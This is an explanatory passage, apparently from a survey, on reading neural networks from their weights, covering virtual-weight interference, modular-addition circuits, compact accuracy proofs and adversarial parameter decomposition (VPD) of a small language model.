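The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" goes to the token "utions". In the training set, "utions" never follows "IN", so whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. It does little damage, because other paths lower the score of "utions" so much that its probability stays tiny. The weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", which all go to plausible continuations in capitals, with "T" first and "E" second.

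It would therefore be wrong to treat the largest weight from "IN" as the model's main rule for that token. The finding concerns a direct connection between two tokens and didn't require extracting or interpreting any features, so a badly chosen feature can't explain it.

In other cases, the largest weights are the important ones. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights promote the East Asian full stop and the first bytes of Chinese characters. Its most negative weights suppress tokens such as "European" and "fran". Ranking these weights by effectiveness instead of size hardly changes their order.

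A feature for the ends of words in French and other European languages lies between these cases. Its largest weights go to tokens in Arabic script and are ineffective or harmful. Ranking the weights by effectiveness moves these down, but some of the most harmful weights stay near the top, mixed with helpful ones, as expected, because effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the predictions, not whether it improves them.

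The weights into a feature can mislead in a different way. One feature is active almost only on line breaks in blocks of code declarations, which are common in Java and C#. Its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, which suggests that it detects a token's position. The weight from the line-break token is positive but small, and spaces and other whitespace have the most negative weights.

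The position weights are nearly irrelevant because positions also reach the feature through attention, where their effect is almost exactly opposite (a line fitted to the two inputs has a slope of −0.993). The two inputs add up to a roughly constant amount, at most about 30% of what the feature needs to become active. The signal that switches the feature on comes through attention from earlier code tokens, such as "public". Line breaks and other whitespace receive similar amounts of this signal, but the negative direct weights stop the feature from responding to the other whitespace.

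The direct weights therefore mainly suppress a signal that arrives by a different path, so a reader who sees only these weights can't tell what they suppress. This problem resembles the one in the XOR network, where a weight's role depends on what else reaches the same unit. It isn't interference in the strict sense, because the negative weights are among the most helpful ones.

To see how common each pattern is, Turner and colleagues sampled 1,111 weights across all six families, oversampling the extremes of effectiveness. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range, but only helpful ones appeared at the top. In every family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Raw size showed a similar gap in only some families. Size is therefore an unreliable guide to a weight's importance, and effectiveness is a good guide only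 at the top of the ranking.

### Removing the interference

If most virtual weights are interference, removing them should leave a network small enough to read. Turner and colleagues removed weights in order of effectiveness, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. They measured it in nats, the unit of cross-entropy loss with natural logarithms:

| Weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss (nats) |
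|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

The model's loss is 3.38, compared with 8.32 for guessing at random among 4,096 tokens, so removing 85% of the weights gives up only 1.4% of the improvement over guessing. Removing the smallest weights first did far worse at every level. But the remaining 50 million weights are still 17 times as many as the original parameters. Keeping only 1% of the weights, roughly the original number, badly hurt the model's performance.

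A better ranking probably wouldn't help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. Tens of percent were still helpful when counting only statistically clear results, which implies tens of millions of helpful weights in a one-layer model. Most of them do very little, since about 2.4% of the sampled weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% account for 99%. Across the full model, that would be about 8 million and 45 million weights. These figures come from adding up the effects of removing weights one at a time, so removing many together could have a larger or smaller effect than they suggest.

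In the same sample, the combined benefit of the helpful weights was about 13 times the combined harm of the harmful ones. This suggests that interference is a much greater problem for someone reading the weights than for the model's performance, at least on text like its training data.

Interference may matter more on other text. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a network fail. They think researchers can probably ignore these weights when studying whether a model is aligned, but they aren't fully convinced. In the three-feature example, an account without interference predicts an output of 1 for A when A and B are both active, but the network gives 0.5. Pruning can't reveal this mistake if that combination never occurs in the data. A pruned description can therefore be faithful to behaviour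 on ordinary text and still leave out part of the mechanism. It doesn't describe an edited version of the model either, because deleting one virtual weight from the original matrices would change others.

Turner and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is the choice of units, not the method of ranking weights. Suppose that 1,000 tokens that end words all raise the scores of the same 1,000 tokens that begin words. Describing this token by token takes a million weights, all of them helpful. Adding an intermediate unit for "a word has just ended" reduces that to 2,000. They suggest that the model may be sparse in some basis made of such units, even though it is dense in terms of tokens and transcoder features. They haven't found such a basis, and the model may instead do a very large number of slightly useful things.

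The current units may be the problem. Several of their transcoder's features are still polysemantic, and they suspect the same of the four attention heads. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features in other models are effectively single neurons. It also found exceptions, such as features that combine several polysemantic neurons into a clear concept of "red". Breaking up the weight matrices might yield better units, but Turner and colleagues expect similar interference between the resulting pieces because these also communicate through the residual stream.

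It is unclear how far the numbers apply to larger models. The model's loss was still falling when training ended, and interference in the toy networks can look different after longer training. Neither measure is practical for every weight in a large model. Helpfulness already required too much compute to measure for all 331 million weights here, and effectiveness doesn't scale well for connections inside the network. Most larger models also have normalisation layers, so any fixed set of virtual weights for them is an approximation.

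## Small networks explained in full from their weights

For a few very small networks, researchers have found terms in which the weights are easy to read. The best-known example is a transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by 113, so for 100 and 50 it gives 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, set out to explain this network completely. It has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Because there are so few pairs, they could check their explanation on all of them.

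### Addition as rotation

Adding hours on a clock turns the hand further, and the hand comes back to the same place after a full turn. The network adds numbers the same way, on a circle with 113 positions. Each number n has the angle w·n, where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is the frequency. When k is 14, adding one to n turns the hand by 14 positions.

The embedding matrix turns the inputs a and b into the sines and cosines of their angles, for several frequencies at once. The attention and MLP layers then combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

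cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Finally, the output weights compare the sum with every possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

This equals 1 for the right answer and less for every other, but with a single frequency some wrong answers score almost as high. With frequency 14 alone, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14 come to 112, one short of the full circle of 113. The network therefore adds up waves of five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which reinforce each other at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere. If all five had equal strength, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is off by 8 would score only 1.4.

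Nanda and colleagues read the embedding and output steps from the weights. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, to the embedding matrix and found sizeable waves at only six frequencies. The later parts of the network hardly use one of these. They then multiplied the MLP's output matrix by the unembedding matrix to get the virtual weights from each neuron to each logit. Ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the other five frequencies, reproduce the resulting matrix with an error below 0.55% of its size.

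They inferred the middle step from activations. In each of the ten directions that the output weights use, the expected sine or cosine of a + b explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the MLP activations. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula with one frequency explained more than 85% of the variance. This established what the MLP layer computes, but not how its ReLU units compute it.

They then changed the network to see whether the explanation held up:

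| Change to the network | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |

Without the ten directions, the network does worse than random guessing, which would give a loss of 4.73. This is strong evidence that the network gets its answers from these directions. But two of the ablations improved the network's performance, so it must also contain something small that the explanation leaves out, though this is harmless for the task.

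The network's training gives some further support for this explanation. The network answered its training pairs correctly long before it could answer new ones, a delay known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured the loss with only the five frequencies and saw the mechanism forming gradually, well before the answers to new pairs improved.

### Clocks and pizzas

A network with a slightly different design may do the same task in another way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared a standard transformer with one whose attention shares are constant. They trained both to add numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59. They concluded that the standard transformer uses the method above, which they named the Clock, and that the other uses a different method, which they named the Pizza.

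The Clock has to multiply the two inputs' sines and cosines, which attention can do. The Pizza only averages the two points on the circle. The average lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre whose direction depends on a + b, and the ReLU units work out which line it is. The two methods give different logits:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)|·cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is close to zero when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although their sums are different. The network compensates for this by using several circles with different frequencies, so that different pairs are opposite on each circle. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the Pizza network, it answered 32.8% of pairs correctly. With three circles, it answered 91.4% correctly,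 while the Clock network answered every pair correctly.

Both complete networks give the right answers, so Zhong and colleagues told the methods apart by how the logits vary. In the Pizza network, the logit of the right answer depended strongly on the distance between a and b. On a scale from 0 (only the distance matters) to 1 (it doesn't matter), the Pizza network scored 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85. When they isolated one circle in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula 75%.

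### How the ReLU layer does its part

Zhong and colleagues checked what the MLP layer does by running it on every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains how the layer works in networks of the Pizza type. Attention in these networks is constant, so each neuron's input is a sum of one term for a and one for b, and both terms can be read from the weights.

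They found that each neuron has one main frequency and a phase φ, which is its own starting position on the circle. Leaving out a factor that all neurons of the same frequency share, a neuron's activation is ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)), and its weight to the logit of c is cos(wc + 2φ). The output phase was almost exactly twice the input phase (R² above 0.99), and the phases were spread roughly evenly around the circle. Adding up such neurons approximates an integral over all phases from −π to π:

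∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ))·cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔·cos(w(a + b − c))

Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under this curve. For a + b = c = 0, the exact area is 0.67. Four evenly spaced neurons give 1.57, eight give 0.79 and sixteen give 0.69.

Grouping neurons by frequency deals with the problem that a weight's effect depends on which units are on. For any input, about half of the neurons in a group are on, and their phases show which half. As the sum a + b changes, the active half moves around the circle of phases, and the group's total effect keeps the same form even though each neuron's effect varies.

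In the main network, the sums differed from the exact integrals by 3% to 5%. Of 151 networks trained from different random starts, only 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron. Those 100 contained 358 groups of neurons with a shared frequency, and in 82% of the groups all the measured errors were below 10%. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) supports the general idea by proving that a ReLU network with wave-shaped weights of this kind and random phases gives the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the network gets wider.

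Yip and colleagues also found that the complete logits of their Pizza network fit the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula (R² of 0.98 against 0.86). Most neurons carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, and it contributes most to the right answer exactly when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. Someone who looked only at the logits, even for every input, would have picked the wrong mechanism.

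### One algorithm or two?

Two papers from 2025 dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are separate algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded two of the original trained networks and examined the inputs to their MLP neurons. If attention in the Clock network had already multiplied the points for a and b, these inputs should trace a circle. In both networks they filled a flat disc instead, as they would if the points had only been added. Networks trained from many random starts gave nearly the same result for both designs. The researchers conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

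This is good evidence against the claim about attention, but it does not contradict the measurements of the logits, which also depend on what happens after the disc. A network that receives a and b side by side, without adding them, has a different internal structure, because it keeps them apart in four dimensions instead of two. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count this as the same family, since flattening the four-dimensional shape gives the disc.

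McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe all these networks at a more general level. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how a few remainders can determine a number. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In their account, the neurons of each frequency narrow the answer down to a set of candidates in a similar but approximate way, and only the right answer fits every set well. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of the modulus (the divisor), and the networks they trained followed this closely.

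They acknowledge that different circuits can carry out this general scheme. Whether these circuits count as one algorithm or several therefore depends partly on how much detail the explanation includes, as with other networks that have more than one valid explanation. The general account is enough to predict how many frequencies a network will need, but predicting what happens when a particular neuron fails requires the detailed account.

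### Turning an explanation into a proof

Even capable researchers disagree about a network this small, so a stricter test than a good fit would help. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proposed one in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They use the explanation to write a program that computes a lower bound on the network's accuracy from its weights. They prove that the bound holds whatever the weights are, so a wrong explanation can make it weak but not false.

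Running the network on every input also proves its accuracy, but requires no understanding of the network. A good explanation should let us guarantee nearly the same accuracy with far less computation. The explanation is judged on both how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the true accuracy and how much computation the guarantee requires.

In one study, transformers were trained to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, a task with 16.8 million possible sequences. Each transformer had one attention head, no MLP layer and about 8,300 parameters. The 151 copies, trained from different random starts, had an average accuracy of 99.92%. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention by about 3.4 before the shares are normalised. For the sequence 3, 5, 9, 10, about 77% of the attention goes to 10 and 22%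 to 9.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 versions of the proof, which use different amounts of this explanation. One version uses the fact that the output is a sum of separate paths, so it checks only lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last (where the network gives its answer) and one other. If the network is right on all such lists made from the numbers in a more varied list, it is also right on that list. Proofs that need less computation also use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. They group all numbers well below the largest and assume the worst about the group.

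| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences of up to three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers together | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle proof is the most impressive result. Its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower than the result of running every sequence, and it takes about four million times less computation. The proof that takes the least computation of the three gives a less convincing guarantee, which would have been only 34.9% without a better way of adding up two kinds of error.

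More accurate explanations also seem to give tighter guarantees. Some of the proofs treat the matrix of attention scores as a single pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee tended to be tighter for networks whose matrix was closer to that pattern, though the relationship was moderate (R² of 0.41 in the clearest case).

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used such proofs to compare explanations of networks that combine two reorderings of five objects into one. Earlier researchers had given two conflicting accounts of these networks. Wu and colleagues found structure in the weights that both accounts had missed, and built a proof from it. The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks and ran three times faster than trying every input.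 They couldn't get any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

This shows that the earlier explanations left out something the proof needed. It doesn't prove them false, since someone might find a better way to use them. For the other 55% of networks, the new explanation may also be incomplete, or the proof may be too conservative.

### Small errors that compound

Every explanation leaves a small part of the network unexplained, and a proof has to allow for the worst values that part could take. In the networks that find the largest number, the attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and both the individual matrices and their product are close to simple patterns. But when Gross and colleagues bounded each matrix's error separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error,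 which made the guarantee useless.

Yip and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. The actual errors in their integrals were 3% to 5%, but the quick proof could only guarantee errors below 48% to 70%. Gaps in one part of the curve partly offset overlaps in another, and they knew no quick way to account for this.

Depth makes it worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* sets out how to build such a proof for a language model from a crosscoder, a set of features that describes all the layers at once. The bound on the error at layer l has the form

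ε(l) = K·ε(l−1) + new error

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input. As an invented example, suppose that every layer adds an error of 0.01 and could at most double the error it receives. After ten layers the bound is 10.23, about a thousand times the error of a single layer, even if the real errors mostly cancel. For the story-writing model, which has 33 million parameters, the method gave meaningful bounds for individual MLP layers but none for the whole model.

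Researchers can avoid the build-up by analyzing only part of the network. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) computed guaranteed limits on how far a simpler stand-in for part of a language model can depart from the original. Each guarantee is local, covering only one layer and the inputs close to one sentence, such as versions with synonyms. Ladner and Althoff say that current verification tools can't handle a full model.

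Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors don't build up, and suggest settling for explanations of what typically happens instead of the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their study, has moved toward explanations of this kind. ARC counts an explanation as good if it yields an accurate estimate of the network's performance from the weights, using no more compute than testing the network on random inputs.

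ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks released in 2026, shows how hard it is to explain even a small network in full from its weights. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. Those that ARC describes in detail read a list one number at a time and output the position of the second-largest. Ten parameters are enough for a list of two numbers. ARC rescaled the hidden units of this ten-parameter network to remove the ambiguity in their scale, then used the signs and relative sizes of the weights to work out that the network fails on about one in 13,000 lists, which matches its measured error rate. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters and reads three numbers.

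Researchers have not yet fully explained a network with 432 parameters that reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. They worked out what five of its sixteen hidden units do. One, for example, approximately stores the largest number seen up to the previous step. They used these ideas to build a larger network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the first network's other units have too many connections to separate in this way, and the researchers' approximations become less accurate as the units become more complex.

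ARC's standard is probably too high for many purposes, since knowing what five units do could already help someone predict certain mistakes. It is still useful for judging how much the successful explanations achieve. The networks that do modular addition have far more than 432 parameters, so whether a network can be explained seems to depend more on how regular its task is than on how many parameters it has.

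### From toy tasks to large models

Similar waves also appear in other networks. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports neurons with a single frequency in networks that add pairs of remainders, such as remainders after division by 3 and by 5. *Assign and Add* (2026) describes a model that must work out the values of variables before adding them, and finds a neuron that almost perfectly matches the known formula. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the same trigonometry in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures. According to *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), other researchers have seen similar waves in large language models doing arithmetic. Researchers can therefore use an explanation of a toy network to decide what to look for in a large one, though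 it would explain only one skill of the large model.

The stricter tests are harder to apply to language models. A proof of accuracy needs an exact definition of a right answer, which exists for a sum but not for a good summary of a report. Researchers could instead prove a limit on the model's loss on a fixed set of texts, but that proof would not cover every input. Listing every input is also infeasible, because even a vocabulary of only 4,096 tokens allows about 10³⁶ different ten-token prompts.

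The choice of units may be the bigger obstacle. Addition with remainders is cyclic, and mathematicians have long described cyclic patterns with sines and cosines, so Nanda and colleagues could apply a Fourier transform to the weights and find almost everything concentrated in five frequencies. Turner, Wu and Batson had no such transform for their one-layer language model.

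## Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition looks for the right units in networks whose tasks, unlike modular addition, have no ready-made mathematical description. It writes each of the network's weight matrices as a sum of simpler matrices. An optimiser searches for these simpler matrices by testing which ones the network needs on each input.

Each piece is a parameter subcomponent, a rank-one matrix of the form u·vᵀ. Its output is the direction u, scaled by how much of the direction v is present in the input. Unlike a single weight, which connects one coordinate to another, a subcomponent can connect any two directions. Like a virtual weight, it has the same function after the residual stream is rotated.

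Take the matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). With p = (1, 1) and q = (1, −1), it can be written as

W = 1.5·p·pᵀ + 0.5·q·qᵀ

Suppose the inputs to this matrix are always multiples of p or q. For the input (1, 1), the first subcomponent produces the whole output, (3, 3). For (1, −1), only the second contributes. Splitting W by its columns also gives two rank-one matrices that add up to W, but both contribute for every such input. The weights alone give no reason to prefer one split over the other, so the choice has to be based on the inputs.

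### Four demands on the pieces

The most developed version of the method comes from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, several of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, published in May 2026. They make four demands:

1. The subcomponents add up to the network's weights.
2. The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
3. Removing the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, doesn't change the output.
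4. Each subcomponent is as simple as possible.

A worthless decomposition can pass the much easier test of removing all the unneeded subcomponents together and checking that the output is preserved. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine one with a separate component for every training text, chosen so that this component alone reproduces the network's output on that text. This decomposition is a lookup table that matches every output in the training set but contains no information about how the network works.

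A less extreme case is a network that copies any vector in a plane, for which two subcomponents are enough. To keep only one active at a time, an optimiser could replace them with eight, each copying one of eight directions spaced 22.5° apart. An input along any of these directions is copied correctly when only the matching subcomponent is on, but the output is four times too large when all eight are on. The third demand excludes this solution by requiring unneeded subcomponents to be harmless whether they are on or off.

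The demand also means that two subcomponents that cancel each other both count as needed. If one adds 5 to an output and the other subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares the method to Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks from a tower without bringing it down. The method's demand is slightly stricter, because in Jenga a block may be safe to remove only while its neighbour is still there.

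This third demand could also turn explanations of single inputs into a global one. If one set of subcomponents is enough for one text and another set is enough for a second, the two sets together should be enough for both texts, because the extra subcomponents don't make the result worse on either.

### From APD to VPD

In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) trace the method through three versions. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), from early 2025, split a network into components that each covered all of its weights, so each component took up as much memory as the network. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), from later that year, used rank-one pieces of single matrices and tested them with random ablations. It recovered known mechanisms in toy networks, and other researchers tried it on one layer of GPT-2 small.

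Random ablations were too weak a test for language models. Bushnaq and colleagues found that, after training with random ablations alone, an optimiser could pick combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents whose removal made the model worse than random guessing. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), trains against such an optimiser and adds a penalty that encourages simple subcomponents.

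### Causal importance, masks and the training loss

VPD trains a second neural network to predict how much the model needs each subcomponent at each position in a text. Its prediction, the causal importance g, lies between 0 (the subcomponent is removable) and 1 (it has to stay). During training, VPD multiplies every subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)·r

where r is a number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1. If g is 0, the mask can take any value. If g is 0.2 and r is 0.5, the mask is 0.6. The masked subcomponents then replace the original weights, and the output should stay the same whatever the values of r.

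Nobody can test every combination, so the loss uses two kinds of sample, alongside three penalties:

loss = β₁·(adversarial error) + β₂·(random error) + β₃·(importance) + β₄·(frequency) + β₅·(remainder)

Both errors are KL divergences between the outputs of the original and masked models. For the random error, VPD draws r at random. For the adversarial error, an optimiser adjusts r to make the divergence as large as possible.

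The importance penalty adds up |g|ᵖ over all subcomponents, with p falling from 2 to 0.4 during training. Two subcomponents with an importance of 0.5 together add 0.5 to the penalty when p is 2 and 1.52 when p is 0.4, while one with an importance of 1 adds 1 in both cases. Training therefore starts with a problem that is easier to optimise and ends by favouring a few fully important subcomponents over many half-important ones.

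The frequency penalty is included because a rank-one matrix can still do two unrelated jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a subcomponent seemed to do one thing when its input was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. The penalty is proportional to n·log₂(1 + n), where n is the number of positions in a batch at which a subcomponent is fully important. Ignoring the constant factor, the penalty is 25.4 for one subcomponent that is fully important at eight positions, but 18.6 in total for two that are each fully important at four. The penalty therefore favors giving jobs that occur at different positions to separate subcomponents.

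The last penalty limits the size of the remainder, which is the difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents. VPD always treats the remainder as unneeded, so the adversary can remove it too.

### A language model in 9,972 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They left the embedding matrices alone and decomposed the other 24 weight matrices, which hold 28 million of the parameters. They provided 38,912 subcomponents for these matrices, and the decomposition used 9,972. On average, the model needs 205 of these, or 2.1%, at each position in a text.

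The decomposition doesn't compress the model as a whole. Each subcomponent of an attention matrix contains 1,536 numbers, and each subcomponent of an MLP matrix contains 3,840, so the 9,972 subcomponents contain between 15 and 38 million numbers in total. A single input, however, involves only 205 subcomponents, which amount to roughly 1% to 3% of the decomposed weights.

To measure how much of the model survives, Bushnaq and colleagues used both the cross-entropy loss and the "pretraining compute recovered". The second figure gives the point in the model's own training at which it was as good as the decomposed version. They left out the remainder in every case:

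| Subcomponents switched on | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed ones, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Each in proportion to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The 82.4% mostly confirms that the subcomponents add up to something close to the original weights. The lower rows test the claim that a few subcomponents are enough. Going from 2.71 to 2.94 means that the typical probability of the correct next token falls by about a fifth. The sparse version is as good as the model was about an eighth of the way through training.

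Low recovery is common for such methods. The only comparable figure that Bushnaq and colleagues know of is 10%, for a sparse substitute for a single layer of GPT-4. They point out that they could have made the lower rows nearly perfect by training for them directly. That would have rewarded the lookup-table solutions that the third demand is meant to exclude.

### How much adversarial robustness is enough?

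The third demand holds only approximately. In a test on fresh text, the damage grew quickly as the adversary had more steps in which to search:

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that always gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, removing only subcomponents labelled unneeded makes the model far worse than this uniform model.

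Bushnaq and colleagues would like more robustness than this but argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. Because of superposition, mechanisms that the network doesn't use on a given text still add a little noise. Suppose that 200 unneeded subcomponents each change some output by 0.01, half of them upwards and half downwards. Their effects cancel out, but an adversary that removes only the downward ones raises the output by 1. To limit this, the researchers make the adversary use the same choices for every text in a test batch, so it has to find systematic flaws rather than exploit the noise on one text.

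Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that how robust a decomposition needs to be depends on its use. If someone wants to delete a model's knowledge of biology, the decomposition needs to withstand the ablations that person might plausibly make, on texts unrelated to biology. This is sensible for editing, since an editor isn't trying to break the model. But it doesn't settle how robust a decomposition must be to count as faithful, because the same decomposition looks tolerable after 20 steps and hopeless after 160, and nobody has a principled reason to stop at either. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether the present decomposition is robust enough for explanations of single texts to add up to a global one.

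### The comparison with transcoders

The main alternative is transcoders, which replace a layer instead of dividing up its weights. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers with either transcoders or VPD subcomponents and measured how much the loss rose. For the same number of active pieces, the loss rose less with VPD, even when they adjusted the count for the different sizes of the pieces.

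The comparison favours VPD in one respect, because VPD learned to match the model's final output, while the transcoders learned to match each layer. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave both methods the same training objectives, VPD no longer had a clear lead, but its performance still fell less than the transcoders' when they tested each method on an objective it had not been trained on.

They also used an "intruder test" to measure how coherent the pieces are. They gave a language model several passages that activate a piece and one that doesn't, and asked it to pick out the odd one. VPD's subcomponents did about as well as ordinary transcoder features, but only after the researchers had discarded importances below 0.1. They discarded these because the decomposed model performs almost as well without them (a loss of 2.95 against 2.94).

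The strongest result in VPD's favour is that the number of pieces it uses barely changes when the researcher provides more. As the number provided grew eightfold, the number active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. A larger transcoder, by contrast, tends to break broad features into narrower ones, so the number of features depends on how many the researcher provides. SPD had once appeared to split its subcomponents, but Bushnaq and colleagues later traced that to a mathematical error that allowed negative importances.

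### Attention that crosses heads

Subcomponents can cover several attention heads at once, which makes it possible to describe mechanisms that don't belong to a single head. The second attention layer uses only 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents, so there are 720 pairs to consider. For each pair, head and distance τ between two tokens, Bushnaq and colleagues calculate a strength:

strength = ‖v_Q‖·‖v_K‖·(u_Qᵀ·R(τ)·u_K)

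Here R(τ) is the rotation from the model's position encoding. Everything in the formula comes from the weights except a sign, which depends on whether each subcomponent's activation is usually positive or negative.

One pair of query and key subcomponents is strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. The query subcomponent matters at 96.7% of positions and the key subcomponent at 99.8%, so the pair makes the layer attend to recent tokens almost regardless of the text. The pair is strongest in the head that researchers using earlier methods would have called the "previous token head", but it has the same effect in several other heads. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query subcomponent hardly affected it.

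Another pair of query and key subcomponents connects linking verbs such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it". The query subcomponent responds to most such verbs, but it usually has an effect only if the text also contains a word that the key subcomponent responds to. The detector is crude, because a verb may attend to an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence. A reader could predict that error from a description of the two subcomponents, but not from the label "detects phrases like *it is*".

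### The princess and her crown

The best argument for adversarial ablation comes from a test on a single sentence, "The princess lost her crown." After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched twice for the smallest set of subcomponents that preserves this prediction, once with the other subcomponents switched off and once with an adversary controlling them.

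The simple method found six subcomponents, on two paths. Four carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to the next position, through the last attention layer. The other two respond to the verb "lost" and raise the scores of pronouns. This explanation is convincing, and parts of it are right. Removing one of the six from the full model changes its top prediction to "his", and the same six also produce "her" after "The lady lost".

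The adversarial method kept 150 subcomponents. The two explanations give "her" these probabilities:

| Treatment of the other subcomponents | Six subcomponents | 150 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random amounts | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Chosen by an adversary | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents are enough to produce the word, but they don't account for the model's probability of 0.586. With everything else off, they give the word a much higher probability than the full model does, because they leave out the paths that favour other words. The other subcomponents also matter, since some combination of them can eliminate the prediction. The larger set is still incomplete, because the adversary can lower the probability to 0.443, and nobody has worked out what all 150 do.

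An adversary working on a single sentence could exploit the kind of noise that Bushnaq and colleagues wanted to exclude, but another of their examples makes this less worrying. Given "< u , v", the model predicts the closing bracket ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing the outputs of the second attention layer at the last position lowers this to 0.015 in the full model. When the researchers removed the same outputs in their 158-subcomponent explanation of the prediction, the probability stayed at about 1 with the subcomponents outside the explanation switched off, but fell to 0.021 with an adversary controlling them. Only the adversarial masks therefore predicted the effect of a real change to the model.

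According to a summary of the work, this casts doubt on most other methods of finding subnetworks in neural networks. That seems fair for methods that only check whether a small subnetwork can produce the right answer by itself, but it doesn't show how wrong any particular published circuit is.

### Editing as a test

If a subcomponent's description is accurate, changing the subcomponent should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a subcomponent that responds to the start of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its output direction u with the direction for the token "o", and the edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

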